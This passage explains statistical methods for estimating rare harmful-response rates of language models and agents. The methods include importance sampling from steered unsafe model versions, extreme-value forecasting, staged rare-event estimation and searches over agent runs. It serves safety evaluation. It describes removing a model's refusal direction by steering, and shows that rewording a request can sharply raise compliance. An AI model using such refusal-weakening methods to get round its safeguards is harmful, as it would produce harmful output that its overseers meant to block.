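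A harm that occurs once in 10 million responses will probably not appear in a million replays. Importance weighting can help here if the developer chooses the source of the responses. Instead of sampling from the candidate, the developer samples from a deliberately unsafe version of it, called q, and corrects for the difference:

estimate = average over q's responses of [π_new(a | x) / q(a | x)] × Y

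The formula is the same as for a log, but the responses come from a source that does harm more often than the candidate. Suppose the candidate's harm rate on some opening is 1 in 10,000. The unsafe version does harm 10% of the time, and each harmful response is exactly 1,000 times as likely to come from it as from the candidate, so each gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the developer sees about 50 harmful responses, and the standard error is about 13% of the true rate. Sampling from the candidate would take about 560,000 responses to reach the same precision.

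A predecessor's log is usually a poor source for this purpose because the developer trained the predecessor not to do harm and can't now choose a worse-behaved one. In the published-password example, each logged run is worth only a ten-thousandth of a live one.

The best possible source would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the candidate:

q(a | x) = π_new(a | x) × Y / h(x)

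where h(x) is the candidate's harm rate on that opening. Every weight would then equal h(x), and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this source without already knowing the candidate's harmful responses, so researchers try to approximate it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built unsafe versions of five small language models by "steering". They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction that separates the two, and partly removed that direction while the model was writing, which made it refuse less often. They then brought the unsafe version closer to the original by averaging the two models' probabilities at each token and by letting the original model finish the response after a certain number of tokens.

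The researchers first showed that a few samples can miss harmful responses. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable response to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random responses per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. With steering, 1,000 samples per request gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers estimate that steering reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 overall, and say that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

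That comparison largely leaves out the rarest harmful responses, where it matters most. The researchers excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful response, so they mainly checked probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 or more. They also report estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which ordinary sampling couldn't confirm.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance that a model complies with a request. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance that Qwen2.5-7B would comply rose from 0.02% to 45%. A rate measured on one opening is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a similar one, so there is good reason to use many real openings.

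Williams and colleagues suggest choosing the openings in a similar way, by oversampling the risky ones and then weighting the results to correct for it. If a filter marks 1% of openings as risky and the developer draws half the sample from them, each risky opening gets a weight of 0.02 and each of the others 1.98. This makes harms in the risky group much easier to measure, but for harms that the filter doesn't anticipate, the sample is only about as informative as a random sample half its size.

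### How faithful must the source be?

An unsafe version may misbehave in different ways from the candidate. Suppose the candidate publishes passwords by committing a settings file or by pasting an error log into a public forum. Steering makes the first 1,000 times as common and the second 1,000 times rarer. A typical sample from the unsafe version will contain only the first, so the estimate will leave out the second, however common it is in the candidate.

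In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem is. They drew a billion responses of up to 50 tokens from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to find the true frequency of rare behaviours such as swearing or using a Chinese character. They then tested many ways of building a source on 21 tasks, where the behaviour's probability ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. No method both used little compute and stayed close to the model's real behaviour. On 9 of the 21 tasks, steering produced the behaviour in fewer than 10% of responses.

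With 960 samples per estimate, the best methods that needed no training had an average error of 3 to 4.5 nats, or a factor of about 20 to 90. The most accurate approach was to collect real examples of the behaviour and train a copy of the model on them. Its average error was still a factor of about four, and each copy took roughly 4 million model runs to build. Four million ordinary samples would contain about 40 examples of a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and counting them would give an error of about 16%. For a single estimate, counting would therefore have been more accurate and taken less compute.

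Most of the large errors were underestimates, as Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem suggests. The number of samples needed is roughly e^K / q(S), where q(S) is the source's rate of the behaviour and K is the KL divergence from the candidate's examples of the behaviour to the source's. When this formula gave 960 samples or fewer, the median error was 7%. When it gave more, the estimates were usually too low, by an amount that grew with the number of samples needed.

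Xun and colleagues mixed the source's token probabilities with the original model's, which reduced the divergence for every method they tried it on. Every method did worse on two harmful behaviours in responses of up to 2,048 tokens than on the short tasks, partly because KL divergence adds up over tokens. Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending their method to conversations that includes the product of ratios over turns and a simulated user, but they tested only single responses.

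A developer can guard against a source that misses some kinds of harm by drawing half of the complete responses from the candidate itself. Every response is then at least half as likely in the combined sample as it is under the candidate, so no weight can exceed 2. This makes a certificate possible, but for harms that the unsafe version doesn't produce, the upper bound is still about 6/n, twice that of an ordinary sample. To get a much lower bound, the developer would have to know that the unsafe version makes every harmful response more likely, including those nobody has thought of. Mixing the two models at each token doesn't keep the weight below this limit, because with equal shares it can reach 2^16, about 65,000, after 16 tokens.

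Developers can also extrapolate from mixtures. Suppose the developer mixes the candidate with its unsafe version and finds harm rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% when the candidate's share is 40%, 60% and 80%. Extending the trend gives an estimate of 0.01% for the candidate alone, from a few thousand samples. But the trend reflects only the harms that the unsafe version commits. If the candidate also commits a harm that the unsafe version doesn't, such as pasting passwords into a forum once in 2,000 responses, its true harm rate is 0.06%, six times the estimate, and samples this small would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

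### Forecasting from the worst openings

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate over opening requests instead. They measure the probability that the model responds harmfully to each request, even when that probability is very small, and then examine how the highest probability grows with the number of requests.

Let p_n be the probability exceeded by one request in n. For large n, extreme value theory (the statistics of record highs and lows) often gives a straight line:

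−ln(−ln p_n) = A + B × ln n

They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extend it. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. The value of −ln p_n then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 has a probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

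The researchers tested this on requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests was too low 72% of the time. In most of the tests, the harmful output was one particular sentence, chosen because its probability is easy to compute.

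An estimate that is too low a third of the time can't serve as a 95% upper bound, although it may help a developer notice a risk that a small test would miss. Jones and colleagues also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. That assumption would fail if users adapted to a new model, a case the experiments don't cover.

### Is an overestimate better than an underestimate?

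Researchers who compare methods for estimating rare-event probabilities have to decide which errors are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a very small model's top choice for the next token is one particular rare token. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that make the model choose that token often found none and gave an estimate of zero.

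Their own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of inputs bring the model fairly close to producing the token, a tenth of those bring it closer still, and so on for six stages, the probability is 0.1^6, or 1 in a million. After each stage, the method discards the inputs that fell short and makes varied copies of the rest. It does this with the model's internal activity instead of real text, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well a fitted curve describes that activity.

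When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on two of three models and nearly tied it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to guess too high. The second kind of scoring is closer to what matters for a safety decision. But a method that usually guesses too high may still guess too low for the next candidate, and Parulekar and Liu don't prove a bound that rules this out.

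### Searching an agent's possible runs

A systematic search can also find rare behaviour that would otherwise be missed. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that explores a tree of an agent's possible actions, a few tokens at a time, and carries out the agent's tool calls in a test environment. The program first tries a wide range of branches, then concentrates on those that look most likely to end in harm. In tests on 72 tasks, with up to ten minutes for each, it found unsafe behaviour that did not appear in the agent's single most probable run.

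The program's "safety score" is meant to be the total probability of the safe runs divided by the total probability of all runs above a chosen likelihood. Even a score of 1, which would mean that every such run is safe, wouldn't limit the agent's harm rate, because runs below the cut-off may be individually unlikely but very numerous. If an agent chooses between two equally likely words at 50 points, it has about 10^15 equally likely runs, and a search that examines a million of them covers about a billionth of the total probability. To turn the score into a certificate, Lin and colleagues would have to count the unexplored probability as harmful, just as a developer who caps importance weights has to count the lost probability.
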